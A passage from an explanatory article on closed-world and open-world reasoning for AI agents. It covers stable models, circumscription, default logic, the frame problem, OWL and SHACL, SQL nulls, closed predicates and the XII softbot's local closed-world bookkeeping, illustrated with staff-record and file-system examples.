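Building the least model from the bottom up avoids circular reasoning. In the method that *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009) describes, the agent starts with no atoms, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it already has, and repeats until nothing changes. From "a if b", "b if c" and the fact c, it gets c, then b, then a. From "a if b", "b if a" and c, it gets only c, so a and b are false. For the robot in the garden, the agent never derives a first room, so it can't derive any others.

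The completion of "p if not p" is "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction. Read as ordinary logic, the rule is consistent and entails p, because if p were false, the rule would make it true. But few people would accept the failure to prove p as a reason to believe p. Denecker and colleagues give a realistic version from access control. A file's owner gives agent A access, and A blocks itself. A block counts only if the agent issuing it has access, so A has access if and only if it does not. The policy is faulty, and the contradiction at least exposes the fault. But a single rule of this kind makes the completion of the entire program contradictory, including the parts unrelated to A.

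### Stable models

In the lunch program, an agent can compute the predicates in layers: first allergies, then exclusions, then servings. It then has the complete list of exclusions before it needs "not excluded". Logicians call such programs *stratified*. The method fails if a predicate depends on its own negation, as some useful predicates do. For example, in many two-player games, a position is winning if the player can move to a position that is not winning for the opponent.

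Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988), in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, handle such programs by guessing a set of true atoms and checking whether the program reproduces the guess. For a program in which names have replaced all variables, and a guess $M$, the check has three steps:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not B" for some atom B in $M$.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, which the guess makes true.
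3. Compute the least model of what is left. If it equals $M$, then $M$ is a *stable model*.

Their worked example has the form of a game with positions 1 and 2, where the only move is from 1 to 2. A player at 2 cannot move and loses, so position 1 should be winning. The program is the fact move(1,2) with the rule "wins(x) if move(x,y) and not wins(y)". Putting the two positions in for $x$ and $y$ gives four rules. The table shows what becomes of them under the guess {move(1,2), wins(1)}:

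| Rule | After steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| wins(1) if move(1,1) and not wins(1) | deleted |
| wins(1) if move(1,2) and not wins(2) | wins(1) if move(1,2) |
| wins(2) if move(2,1) and not wins(1) | deleted |
| wins(2) if move(2,2) and not wins(2) | wins(2) if move(2,2) |

The fact move(1,2) triggers the surviving rule for wins(1). Nothing triggers the surviving rule for wins(2), because there is no move from 2 to itself. The least model is therefore {move(1,2), wins(1)}, which equals the guess, so the guess is stable. The guess {move(1,2), wins(2)} is not stable. Under it, the two rules that contain "not wins(2)" drop out, and the remaining two need moves that do not exist, so the least model contains only move(1,2).

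Stable models give the intuitive answer for "p if p": the only stable model is the empty set, so p is false. The rule "p if not p" has no stable model. If we guess that p is false, the rule produces p, and if we guess that p is true, the rule is removed and nothing produces p. One faulty rule can therefore leave a whole program without a stable model, just as it can make the completion inconsistent.

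Some programs have several stable models. If the game also has a move from 2 back to 1, position 1 is winning in one stable model and position 2 in another. The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" also have two stable models, one where only p is true and one where only q is true. Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed their definition for programs with exactly one stable model, and thought there was hardly any reasonable way to choose between two symmetrical models.

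Researchers then split into two groups, in what the *Primer* calls the "Great Logic Programming Schism". One group kept a single model for each program. Its most popular proposal, the *well-founded semantics*, can leave an atom undefined, so the faulty access policy leaves A's access undefined but does not affect the rest of the program. The other group accepted several models and used them in *answer set programming*, where a program describes a search problem and each stable model is a solution. A program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another has 92 stable models, one for each solution. When a program describes an agent's beliefs about its surroundings, though, several stable models mean that the rules allow several possible states of the world, and an agent that acts on the first one it finds is mistaking an arbitrary choice for knowledge.

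### Circumscription and default logic

The methods above apply mainly to rules and facts. Two proposals from 1980 extend the same kind of inference to any statement of first-order logic. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, formalised the way people "jump to the conclusion" that the objects they can show to have a property are the only ones that do. *Circumscribing* a predicate $P$ in a statement $A$ adds the claim that no smaller set of objects would do in place of $P$:

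$$A(P) \land \neg \exists p\, \bigl[A(p) \land p < P\bigr]$$

Here $p < P$ means that every object with property $p$ has property $P$, but not the other way round. Circumscription therefore keeps only the models in which the set of objects with property $P$ is minimal. For the school's message, those are the models in which exactly one child is allergic, so the agent concludes that Ana and Ben are not both allergic. Minker's rule does not support this conclusion. Reiter's counterexample to this sort of conclusion was a coin thrown onto a chessboard. The coin can land on a white area, a black area or both, but minimising the areas it touches rules out both.

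McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, minimised abnormality instead of ordinary properties. The rule "birds fly" becomes "birds that are not abnormal fly", and the agent assumes as few abnormal things as the facts allow. If it knows only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, it must treat Tweety as abnormal and withdraw the conclusion.

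The designer must also specify which other predicates may change while the agent minimises abnormality. If the set of flying things is fixed, a situation in which Tweety does not fly can be minimal, because the agent may compare it only with other situations in which Tweety does not fly, and Tweety is abnormal in all of them. The agent concludes that Tweety flies only if "flies" is allowed to vary.

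Reiter's *default logic* (1980) adds inference rules, called defaults, that depend on consistency. A default with premise $F$, justification $G$ and conclusion $H$ lets an agent conclude $H$ if it believes $F$ and its beliefs don't contradict $G$. In the default that birds fly, $F$ is "x is a bird", and $G$ and $H$ are both "x flies". The closed-world assumption for $P$ is the default that has no premise and has "not $P(x)$" as both $G$ and $H$.

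This definition is circular, because what the agent may conclude depends on what it believes, which includes those conclusions. In 1978, Reiter had found it unacceptable that the result could depend on the order of the inference steps. Given "if A cannot be proved, infer B" and "if B cannot be proved, infer A", an agent keeps whichever conclusion it draws first. Default logic accepts both outcomes. It calls each set of beliefs that agrees with its own defaults an *extension*, and a theory may have several. With the school's message, the agent can assume that Ana is not allergic. It must then believe that Ben is, so the default for Ben no longer applies. Starting with Ben gives the opposite result.

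| Method | Conclusions from "Ana or Ben is allergic" | Grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter's closure | contradiction | contradiction |
| Minker's rule | at least one child is allergic, possibly both | not allergic |
| Circumscription | exactly one child is allergic | not allergic |
| Default logic | one extension with only Ana allergic, another with only Ben | not allergic in either |

In the robot's case, Minker's answer is the most faithful to what the caller said. A robot using default logic can be just as careful about whom to serve if it accepts only what holds in every extension, because it then clears neither child.

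### Why an agent needs two negations

A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming. Gelfond and Lifschitz used this example, which they owed to McCarthy, in a 1991 paper that added a second kind of negation to logic programs. There are two ways to write the rule:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross} &\leftarrow \text{not train}\\
\text{cross} &\leftarrow \neg\,\text{train}
\end{aligned}$$

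The upper rule uses negation as failure, so the bus crosses if the agent has no proof that a train is coming. An agent that has a broken camera, or that never looked, has no such proof and drives on. The lower rule uses ordinary negation, often called *strong* or *classical* negation in this setting. The agent must prove that no train is coming, so with a broken camera it doesn't cross.

The extended programs can answer "yes" if the agent's conclusions include an atom, "no" if they include its strong negation, and "unknown" if they include neither. In the 1988 version, an atom missing from the stable model was false. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes the 1991 paper on this difference. In the 1991 paper, the agent knows nothing about an atom if neither the atom nor its negation appears.

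With both negations, a designer can close one predicate in a single line:

$$\neg P \leftarrow \text{not } P$$

Leaving that line out keeps the predicate open. The designer can also add conditions. For the crossing, the rule could be "there is no train if the track sensor is working and has not reported one". The absence of a report then counts as evidence only while the sensor works. This rule expresses the previous section's distinction between "not asked" and "no known allergy".

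Strong negation alone would not be enough, because an agent also needs rules about its own ignorance. In another example from 1991, a school interviews a student for a scholarship if it can prove neither that the student is eligible nor that the student is ineligible:

$$\text{interview}(x) \leftarrow \text{not eligible}(x),\ \text{not } \neg\,\text{eligible}(x)$$

Denecker and colleagues discuss an example with three students. Mary is eligible because she has high grades. Brit belongs to a minority and would be eligible with fair grades, but the school has no record of Brit's grades. David has fair grades and does not belong to a minority, a combination that the policy doesn't cover. The rule requires an interview for both Brit and David. An interview may well settle Brit's case by revealing the missing grades. David's file already has all the information the policy uses, so the school needs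 to make a decision about the policy. An agent that asks a person whenever it gets the answer "unknown" should therefore also check why the answer is unknown.

Logicians still disagree about what "not" means in programs that have only negation as failure. Gelfond and Lifschitz read it as "the agent does not know that". Clark's tradition reads it as "it is false that", because it treats a program as a full definition of its predicates. Denecker and colleagues point out that two programmers can get the same output from the same program and disagree about what it means. In their example, an earthquake separates a man from his family, and the only rule is "unhappy if not safe", where "safe" refers to the family. The program concludes that he is unhappy under either reading. If "not" means "not known", he is unhappy because he does not know that they are safe. If the program fully defines "safe",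 having no rule for it means that they are not safe. A rescue agent that passed on this second reading would be telling the man that his family was not safe when nobody had observed this.

### What a classical planner closes

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. This approach goes back to STRIPS, which the Stanford Research Institute developed for a robot around 1970. A state is a list of true atoms, and the planner treats every other atom as false. An action has lists of preconditions, atoms it adds and atoms it deletes. If the lunch robot moves from the kitchen to the hall, the planner deletes "robot in kitchen" and adds "robot in hall". If "cup in cupboard" was on the list, it stays there, so the planner still treats it as true.

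The designer has closed two things here, the initial state and the effects of each action. The designer also assumes that nothing happens between the robot's actions, so Ana doesn't take the cup while the robot is in the hall. Planners that drop these assumptions have to reason about what they don't know and sometimes act to find out.

Inferring that the cup is still in the cupboard after a move is harder in first-order logic than in STRIPS, because a description of what moving changes doesn't imply that the cup stayed where it was. The designer would need a separate axiom for each action and each property it leaves unchanged, such as "painting an object does not change its location". With 40 actions and 60 properties, there could be nearly 2,400 of these *frame axioms*. The *frame problem* is how to avoid having to write and use them.

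The obvious remedy is to assume by default that every property persists unless the agent can prove that the action changes it. Reiter described this default as the dual of the closed-world assumption, because the agent infers that a fact still holds when it cannot prove that the fact has stopped holding.

In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale showed that the simplest version of this default can go wrong. In their example, Fred is alive and someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at him. Shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, and waiting has no listed effects. Circumscription minimises the number of changes that count as abnormal, in the sense of leaving none that it could remove. It finds two minimal models:

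| Model | While waiting | At the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | the gun stays loaded | Fred dies |
| Unexpected | the gun becomes unloaded | Fred stays alive |

Each model has one abnormal change, and neither set of changes contains the other. So the agent cannot conclude that Fred dies, even though nothing in the story unloads the gun. Default logic has the same problem and produces two extensions.

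One repair is to prefer models in which changes happen as late as possible. This rules out the unexpected model, in which the gun becomes unloaded before it is fired, but it fails when the agent has to explain something that has already happened. If a car is in a car park in the morning and gone in the evening, the agent concludes that somebody took it at the last possible moment.

Negation as failure handles the Yale example if the designer writes the rules in the direction of time. A property persists if the agent cannot prove that it changed, and the only rule for change is that shooting a loaded gun kills Fred. No rule concludes that waiting unloads the gun, so the gun stays loaded, the shot kills Fred, and there is one stable model. Circumscription produces the unexpected model because it treats the shooting rule as an ordinary conditional. Unlike a rule in a logic program, which runs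 only forwards, a conditional can also be used backwards to infer that if Fred survived, the gun was not loaded.

Reiter's solution of 1991 stays within first-order logic and has the same form as Clark's completion. For each property, a *successor-state axiom* lists everything that can make it true or false. If only loading loads a gun and only unloading empties it, the axiom is:

$$\text{loaded after } a \;\leftrightarrow\; a = \text{load} \,\lor\, (\text{loaded before } a \,\land\, a \neq \text{unload})$$

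The gun stays loaded after waiting because waiting is not an action that unloads it. The designer needs about one axiom per property instead of one for every action-property pair. This solves the frame problem for actions whose effects the designer can list in full. If the list is incomplete, the omission leads to a false prediction. For example, if a robot carries a tray from the kitchen to the hall and its axioms mention the tray but not the cup on it, the robot will conclude that the cup is still in the kitchen.

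Preconditions have been harder to deal with, since nobody can list them all. McCarthy began *Circumscription* with this difficulty, which he called the *qualification problem*. His main illustration was the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out missing oars, a leak, or a bridge half a mile away, yet a person who solved it by walking to a bridge would be missing the point. Circumscription lets the agent assume that the boat works unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those the facts require.

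Circumscription only partly solves the problem. The agent no longer has to prove that there are no obstacles before it acts, and it can withdraw that assumption when it learns of a leak. But someone still has to tell the agent that a leak stops a boat. If an obstacle is outside the agent's vocabulary, circumscription gives the same answer as if the obstacle did not exist.

An agent that relies on defaults must also undo the conclusions it drew from a default that turns out to be false. Reiter's example was a trip-planning program that assumes, for lack of other information, that the traveller starts from Palo Alto. If the traveller turns out to live in Los Angeles, the program should redo the first leg, and perhaps the last, but can keep the rest. To identify which parts to redo, it must store the defaults that each conclusion depends on.

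## Reasoning when the model is taken as incomplete

An agent that treats anything missing from its model as unknown would not have assumed that the traveller starts from Palo Alto. It accepts only conclusions that hold whatever the unknown facts turn out to be, so it can conclude much less.

### Certain answers

Suppose a program answers questions about the staff of a small company. Bea owns the company and has three employees: Ann, Carl and Dev. Bea manages Carl, and Carl manages Dev. The records show that Bea has first-aid training and Dev does not, but not whether Carl does. Under a company rule, every employee has a manager, but nobody has recorded one for Ann.

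A *certain answer* to a query is one that the knowledge base entails, so it is correct in every model:

$$\mathrm{cert}(q, KB) = \{a : q(a) \text{ is true in every model of } KB\}$$

Here $q$ is the query and $a$ ranges over the names in the knowledge base. In Reiter's school example, the open-world answer to "who does not teach B?" was the set of certain answers, which was empty. Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, trace the idea of certain answers to the late 1970s and describe it as the dominant standard of correctness for incomplete data.

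Now someone asks whether a person with first-aid training manages a person without it. The program can't prove this of any particular pair, because both pairs involve Carl, whose training is unknown, so it has to consider two cases. If Carl has the training, the answer is "yes" because he manages Dev, who doesn't have it. If Carl lacks the training, the answer is still "yes" because Bea, who has it, manages him. The answer is therefore certain.

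The question of *who* that trained manager is has no certain answer, because it is Carl in one case and Bea in the other. A closed-world agent would answer "Bea", which is right only if Carl lacks the training. An open-world agent that only looked for a provable pair would wrongly answer "I don't know" to the yes-or-no question.

### Ann's manager in OWL and SHACL

The Web Ontology Language (OWL), maintained by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a standard language for writing *ontologies*, which are sets of general statements about classes and relations. An ontology usually accompanies a graph of simple facts such as "Carl has manager Bea". If one file on the web lists no manager for Ann, that is poor evidence that she has none, because anyone may publish more facts about her elsewhere. Two publishers may also use different names for the same person. OWL therefore makes neither the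 closed-world assumption nor the unique-name assumption.

In the notation of description logic, the family of logics behind OWL, the company rule is:

$$\text{Employee} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\text{hasManager}$$

This means that every member of the class Employee has at least one manager. Since Ann is an employee, an OWL reasoner infers that she has a manager, but it has no name for that person and reports no error. The manager could be Bea, Carl, Dev, someone missing from the records, or even Ann herself. The reasoner answers "yes" when asked whether Ann has a manager, and returns an empty list when asked who the manager is.

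SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is W3C's language for checking such graphs, and it treats the recorded facts as complete. Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026), in *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, give a constraint that every person has at least one name. The same pattern works for managers:

```
:EmployeeShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :Employee ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :hasManager ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
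```

A SHACL validator counts Ann's recorded managers, finds none and reports a violation. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft revision of the 2017 standard, also has a setting that allows only listed properties. In its introductory example, a person may have a social security number, an employer and a type, and the validator rejects any other property.

The two results are compatible because OWL's conclusion is about the company, where Ann does have a manager if the rule is true, while SHACL reports only that the records don't list one. A designer who relies on the OWL rule alone to catch missing entries will get no warning.

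### Surprises and how to get a "no"

OWL also treats other rules that a database would use as checks as grounds for inference. Suppose nobody may have more than one manager. Carl is already recorded as Dev's manager, and someone enters by mistake that Bea manages Dev. A database with that rule would reject the entry. An OWL reasoner concludes that Bea and Carl are the same person. It then infers that Carl has first-aid training, as Bea does, and that he manages himself, because Bea manages him. The mistake produces a contradiction only if the ontology also includes a statement that Bea and Carl are different people.

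Suppose another rule is that anything that manages someone is a person, and a typing error records the office printer as Dev's manager. The reasoner infers that the printer is a person. To expose the error, the designer has to state that the printer is a device and that the classes of devices and people are *disjoint*, meaning they have no members in common.

A negative answer in OWL always needs a statement that rules out the alternative:

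| Question | Answer from the original records | Statements that make the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the printer a person? | unknown | The printer is a device, and no device is a person. |
| Does Bea manage Dev? | unknown | Nobody has more than one manager, and Bea and Carl are different. |
| Is Dev a manager? | unknown | Bea and Carl are the only managers, and Bea, Carl and Dev are all different. |
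| Does Carl manage more than one person? | unknown | Carl manages only Dev. |

The third row shows why a closed list isn't enough by itself. Without the statement that the three people are different, "Dev" could be another name for Carl.

Closing lists can also produce positive answers. If Bea and Carl are the only managers, Carl manages only Dev, and Ann and Dev are different people, then Ann's manager must be Bea, even though nobody recorded this. If the list of people Carl manages is out of date, that answer may be wrong.

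### SQL's partial compromise

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses *null* to mark an individual cell as unknown. In a "staff" table with one row per employee, Carl's manager is Bea, Dev's is Carl and Ann's is null. In Guagliardo and Libkin's model, a table with nulls stands for all the complete tables that can be made by replacing each null with a value. None of these tables has an extra row, so the list of employees stays closed.

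SQL handles nulls with a third truth value, "unknown". Comparing anything with a null gives "unknown", and so does negating "unknown". "Unknown or true" is true, "unknown and false" is false, and any other combination involving "unknown" is unknown. A query returns only the rows for which its condition is true.

This goes wrong when the answer needs case analysis. The following query adapts Guagliardo and Libkin's example to the company:

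```sql
SELECT name FROM staff
WHERE manager = 'Bea' OR manager <> 'Bea'
```

Ann is a certain answer because her manager, whoever that is, either is or isn't Bea. But SQL evaluates each comparison separately, gets "unknown or unknown", and returns only Carl and Dev.

SQL can also return answers that are not certain. This query looks for employees who manage nobody:

```sql
SELECT s.name FROM staff s
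WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT * FROM staff t WHERE t.manager = s.name)
```

It returns Ann and Dev, although Dev may be Ann's manager. If the programmer writes the condition as "name NOT IN (SELECT manager FROM staff)" instead, the query returns nobody, because a single null in the list of managers prevents the condition from ever being true. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) compares three common ways of subtracting one table from another. When the first table contains 1 and a null and the second contains only a null, one query returns nothing, another returns both rows, and the third returns only the row with 1. Aref and colleagues also point out that SQL treats "unknown" as false when it selects rows but as true when it checks constraints. A constraint that nobody may be their own manager would therefore accept Ann's null.

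SQL's designers chose speed over certain answers. For a fixed query, SQL's method belongs to AC⁰, a class of very easy problems, whereas computing certain answers can be coNP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Guagliardo and Libkin describe a way to rewrite queries so that they return only certain answers, though they may miss some. In tests, the largest group of rewritten queries took 1% to 4% longer than the originals. A second group ran faster, and a third ran at a quarter to half of the original speed. So a database can often avoid SQL's wrong answers with little slowdown, as long as it doesn't have to find every certain answer.

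A null also doesn't record why a value is missing. A survey of database practitioners that Aref and colleagues cite found 23 uses of null, including "not applicable", "exists but unknown", "no information" and values deliberately withheld. If Ann turned out to be a contractor and the rule didn't apply to her, she would no longer belong in the answer to the query about Bea.

Aref and colleagues propose removing nulls from query languages. Their method splits a table into one table for each property, and Ann has no row in the table of managers. They also argue for ordinary two-valued logic, which gives the same results as SQL's logic on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks. This would make queries easier to understand, but to interpret Ann's missing row, the agent still needs to know whether the table of managers is complete.

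### Mixing open and closed predicates

Many agents have both complete and incomplete sources. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018), in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, give the example of OpenStreetMap, whose geographical data might be treated as complete and its annotations as incomplete. They define a certain answer as one that holds in every model where each closed predicate is true of exactly the things the data list, while open predicates may be true of more. Closing a predicate rules out models, so it can add certain answers but never remove any.

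Suppose the company's list of managers, Bea and Carl, is closed, while the record of who manages whom stays open. Bea works in Leeds and Carl in York. Ann's unnamed manager must be on the list, so she certainly has a manager in Leeds or York, but neither city is certain by itself. Lutz and colleagues use an example of this form to show where the difficulty comes from.

With one employee, the agent has two cases to check. With 20 employees whose managers are unrecorded, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to assign them to the two managers, and a certain answer has to hold in all of them. Lutz and colleagues prove that a shortcut is unlikely, by encoding a hard logical puzzle as data of this kind. Each true-or-false variable in the puzzle becomes an employee with an unrecorded manager, where Bea stands for "true" and Carl for "false". The query tests whether at least one condition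 of the puzzle fails, and its answer is a certain "yes" exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

The usual measure of this computational difficulty is *data complexity*, or how the work grows with the amount of data while the rules and the query stay fixed. Lutz and colleagues study DL-Lite and EL, two lightweight ontology languages that underlie simplified versions of OWL. When every predicate is open, answering the standard kinds of query is in AC⁰ for DL-Lite and takes polynomial time for EL. Closing some predicates can make it coNP-complete in both languages.

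For any ontology and choice of closed predicates in these two languages, either all the standard queries are easy or some are coNP-complete, and a program can quickly determine which. The easy cases are exactly those in which closing the predicates changes no answers, unless the data contradict the ontology. A designer who wants extra answers from closure must therefore accept that some queries may be slow. A particular query may still be fast. In DL-Lite, queries that don't involve unnamed objects are guaranteed to be fast, provided that no rule makes an open relation part of a closed one. This guarantee covers "Does Bea manage Ann?" but not "Does Ann have a manager in Leeds?"

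Marconi and Rosati (2025), in *Consistent Query Answering over Existential Rules with Open and Closed Predicates*, work out the cost for a wider range of rules. They separate rules that conclude something about an open predicate, which add knowledge, from rules that conclude something about a closed one, which can only act as constraints:

| Rules that add knowledge | Data complexity with no constraints on closed predicates | With such constraints |
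|---|---|---|
| They never introduce unnamed objects | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| They may introduce unnamed objects but never feed back into themselves | AC⁰ | up to coNP-complete |
| Each has a single condition, and they may feed back into themselves | AC⁰ | exponential time or worse |

The company belongs in the middle row because the rule about managers introduces an unnamed object, and the closed list of managers constrains it. If every manager is also an employee, Ann's manager needs a manager too, and so on, which moves the company to the bottom row, where the worst cases provably need exponential time. Combining unnamed objects with closed lists takes a lot of computation because the agent has to consider every way of matching them. Reasoning in the top row takes little computation because there is nothing to match.

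Closing the relation "has manager" itself would turn the company rule into a check, like SHACL's. Ann has no manager in the data, so the data would then contradict the rule. A SHACL validator reports such a violation and continues, but a contradictory knowledge base entails everything. In Marconi and Rosati's example, the list of cities is closed and an entry gives someone's birthplace as "usa", which isn't on the list. The knowledge base then entails that Tom is a person, although it contains no facts about Tom.

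Their remedy is to reason from *repairs*, the largest parts of the data that are consistent with the rules, and to accept only what follows from every repair. In the company example, the only repair deletes the fact that Ann is an employee. The other answers become usable again, but a program that sends the staff newsletter from the repaired data would leave Ann out because an entry about her manager is missing. Someone should therefore see the contradiction before the program repairs it. Reasoning from repairs can also raise the complexity further.

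#### SHACL checks on inferred facts

A designer may want to run SHACL checks on the facts that an ontology implies as well as those on record. The SHACL draft permits this but doesn't require validators to support it. Certain answers, which are those that hold in every model, are a poor basis for such checks. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) shows this with an example in which Linda has a pet bird called Blu. If a constraint requires Linda to have a pet that is not a dog, a check over all models fails, because no statement rules out Blu being both a bird and a dog.

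Oudshoorn and colleagues instead check the constraints in a single model, which contains the recorded facts and as little else as the ontology requires. In that model, Carl gets no extra manager because he already has Bea, while Ann gets one unnamed manager with no other properties. This reverses the results of two checks on Ann:

| Constraint | Recorded facts only | With the facts the ontology implies |
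|---|---|---|
| Ann has at least one manager | fails | passes |
| All of Ann's managers have first-aid training | passes, because she has none on record | fails, because the unnamed manager has no recorded training |

A designer who wants to find missing managers should run the first check before adding inferred facts. The second check is more informative after they are added, since on the recorded facts alone it passes only because the data are missing.

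Checking one model also takes less computation than checking all of them. For the Horn ontologies that Oudshoorn and colleagues study, the computation grows polynomially with the size of the data, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology and constraints, even for very simple ontologies. The model may be infinite, as it is when every manager needs a manager, so their method works from a finite description of it. The tool in *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* builds the ontology into the SHACL constraints in advance, so any validator can use them. To avoid the exponential growth, it leaves out rules that introduce unnamed objects, such as "every employee has a manager".

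### The case for each default

The main argument for the open-world default is that it never leads an agent to conclude that something is false just because it isn't recorded. This matters most when an agent combines sources. Suppose the personnel file lists no manager for Ann, but an organisation chart lists Bea. An agent that treated the personnel file as complete would have concluded that Ann has no manager, which the chart contradicts. An open-world agent adds the new fact and keeps everything it had already concluded.

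This protection covers only errors caused by missing information. If a recorded fact or a rule is wrong, an open-world agent can still draw false conclusions from it, as it did when one mistaken entry merged Bea and Carl. It may even be slower than a closed-world agent to notice such errors, because more situations are compatible with what it knows.

The argument for the closed-world default is that people often need an answer that open-world reasoning can't give. Suppose the owner asks the program to send a training-day invitation to every employee who manages nobody. The program invites no one because, as with the question of who does not teach B, there are no certain answers until somebody states that a list is complete. Inviting no one is a mistake too, even though the program has asserted nothing false.

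An agent can reduce this problem by computing possible answers as well as certain ones. Guagliardo and Libkin's rewriting produces a second query that returns every possible answer but may also return some wrong ones. If the rows of the earlier staff table are closed, only Ann's manager is unknown, and nobody manages themselves, then Ann certainly manages nobody and Dev possibly does not manage anyone either. The program can invite Ann at once and ask whether Dev manages her. If it only needs to plan how many chairs to put out, it can count both without asking.

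All of this requires the agent to know which parts of a source are complete. *Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (Payne, Tamma and Daga, 2026) points out that standard descriptions of published knowledge graphs cover contents, size and licensing, but not how to interpret an empty result. It proposes that publishers add a completeness statement for each predicate and list the kinds of inference the source supports, so that an agent can check both before relying on the source. Without a completeness statement, an agent that queries a source for Ann's manager and gets an empty list can report only that the source doesn't list one.

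## Keeping track of local completeness while acting

An agent can also find out for itself that a list is complete. A robot that opens a cupboard and looks at every shelf knows what the cupboard contains, at least until someone puts something else in it. To use this knowledge, the robot has to record which lists its actions have completed and delete a record when a later action makes it false.

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner that does this bookkeeping, called XII for "eXecution and Incomplete Information". XII controlled a *softbot*, a software robot whose actions were Unix commands. Some commands, such as listing a directory, only gathered information, while others moved, compressed or deleted files. A classical planner would have needed a full list of files at the start, but XII could begin with no information.

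### Two stores and three answers

XII's first store holds individual facts, each marked true or false, such as "paper.tex is in the directory /tex". It cannot hold every false fact, because there is no end to the possible names of files that are not in /tex. The second store therefore holds *local closed-world* (LCW) statements, which record where the first store is complete:

$$\text{LCW}(\Phi):\ \text{every true instance of } \Phi \text{ is in the first store}$$

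Here $\Phi$ is a formula with variables, and an instance puts names in their place. If $\Phi$ is "file $f$ is in /tex", the statement means that the first store lists every file in /tex. To find out whether an atom $P$ is true, XII takes up to three steps:

1. If $P$ is in the first store, return the truth value recorded there.
2. Otherwise, if the second store entails LCW($P$), return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

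Suppose the softbot lists /tex with the command `ls -a` and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex. If it then checks whether foo is in /tex, it gets "false" at the second step. For a directory it has never listed, it gets "unknown". Golden and colleagues stress that the agent has run a command that reports every file, so it is not assuming a closed world.

XII derives these completeness statements itself, so the designer does not have to write them by hand. The description of `ls -a` specifies that the command reports all the files in a directory, and XII infers from this that running it gives a complete list. XII can also combine statements. If it has complete lists of the files that Smith owns and the files in /tex, it can find Smith's files in /tex without running another command.

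### Gaining and losing completeness

Suppose the softbot needs the length of every file in the directory /papers, which contains a.tex and b.tex. The table follows two completeness statements, one about which files are there and one about the files together with their lengths:

| Action | Knows every file? | Knows every file's length? |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | no | no |
| List the directory with lengths | yes | yes |
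| Move in c.tex, whose length is unknown | yes | no |
| Measure c.tex | yes | yes |
| Compress b.tex | yes | no |

Golden and colleagues call the problem with c.tex *domain growth*, because the set of files gains a member about which the agent may lack information. The list of files stays complete, since the agent knows what it moved. Compressing b.tex causes *information loss*, because the file's length changes and the agent has not measured the new length. After moving a file out of the directory, the agent still knows the lengths of all the remaining files.

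XII looks for these problems while it plans. If one step collects the lengths and a later step uses them, XII checks whether any step that might come between them could make the lengths incomplete. If so, it can move that step earlier or later, add a step that measures the new file, or make sure the file falls outside the set of files the plan needs to know about. For example, if the plan needs only the lengths of PostScript files, moving in a file of another type is harmless.

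Actions that change the world can make an agent's knowledge of some part of it complete, as well as make it incomplete. An agent that deletes everything in a directory knows that the directory is empty, even if it had never listed the files.

### Why "protect all files" needs completeness

Suppose the goal is to write-protect every file in /tex. A classical planner replaces this goal with a list of smaller ones, "protect paper.tex" and "protect proofs.tex", and achieves each in turn. This works only if the list includes every file. An open-world planner could protect every file it knew about and still not know whether it had reached the goal, because /tex might contain others.

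XII has two ways around this. Sometimes one command affects everything in a directory, so the agent does not need the file names. XII must then make sure that no later step adds an unprotected file. If there is no such command, XII makes completeness a goal. It runs `ls -a`, writes a subgoal for each file listed, and plans the remaining steps.

The second method requires XII to act before it has finished planning, because it cannot write the subgoals until it has seen the list. Acting early is risky if the agent cannot undo the action. Golden and colleagues compare the problem to the story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must choose between two doors, one that saves him and one that kills him, and can find out which is which only by opening one. They therefore could not say what it would mean for a planner like XII to find every solution.

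### Knowing when to stop looking

An agent can also use completeness information to recognize when more searching is pointless. Suppose a softbot is looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80, and the airline offers none. If the softbot doesn't know that the airline's list covers all its own flights, it will go on to query travel agents, perhaps contacting the same one several times because several directories list it. XII skips any information-gathering action if its completeness statements already determine the result, along with any steps that would only prepare for that action.

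Golden and colleagues tested this on two sets of Unix problems, such as finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contained the word "theorem". They ran the softbot with and without LCW statements and stopped it if it reached 100 seconds of computing time:

| Problem set | LCW statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | Computing time (seconds) | Problems unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
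| 22 problems, 13 solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

The number of steps fell by a factor of about 13 in the first set and 2.5 in the second. The gap makes sense because nine problems in the first set had no solution. An agent can give up on such a problem only when it knows there is nowhere left to look, and without LCW statements the softbot kept repeating searches. Even in a typical file search, it ran 16 unnecessary directory listings. The bookkeeping added less than 15% to the time per plan.

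Etzioni et al. (1997), in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, report that the method cut the number of actions by a factor of one hundred. An inference took about 2 milliseconds and an update about 1.2. The method is sound but incomplete, so it never draws a conclusion its records don't support but sometimes answers "unknown" even when they determine the answer. In the experiments, it made over 99% of the desired inferences.

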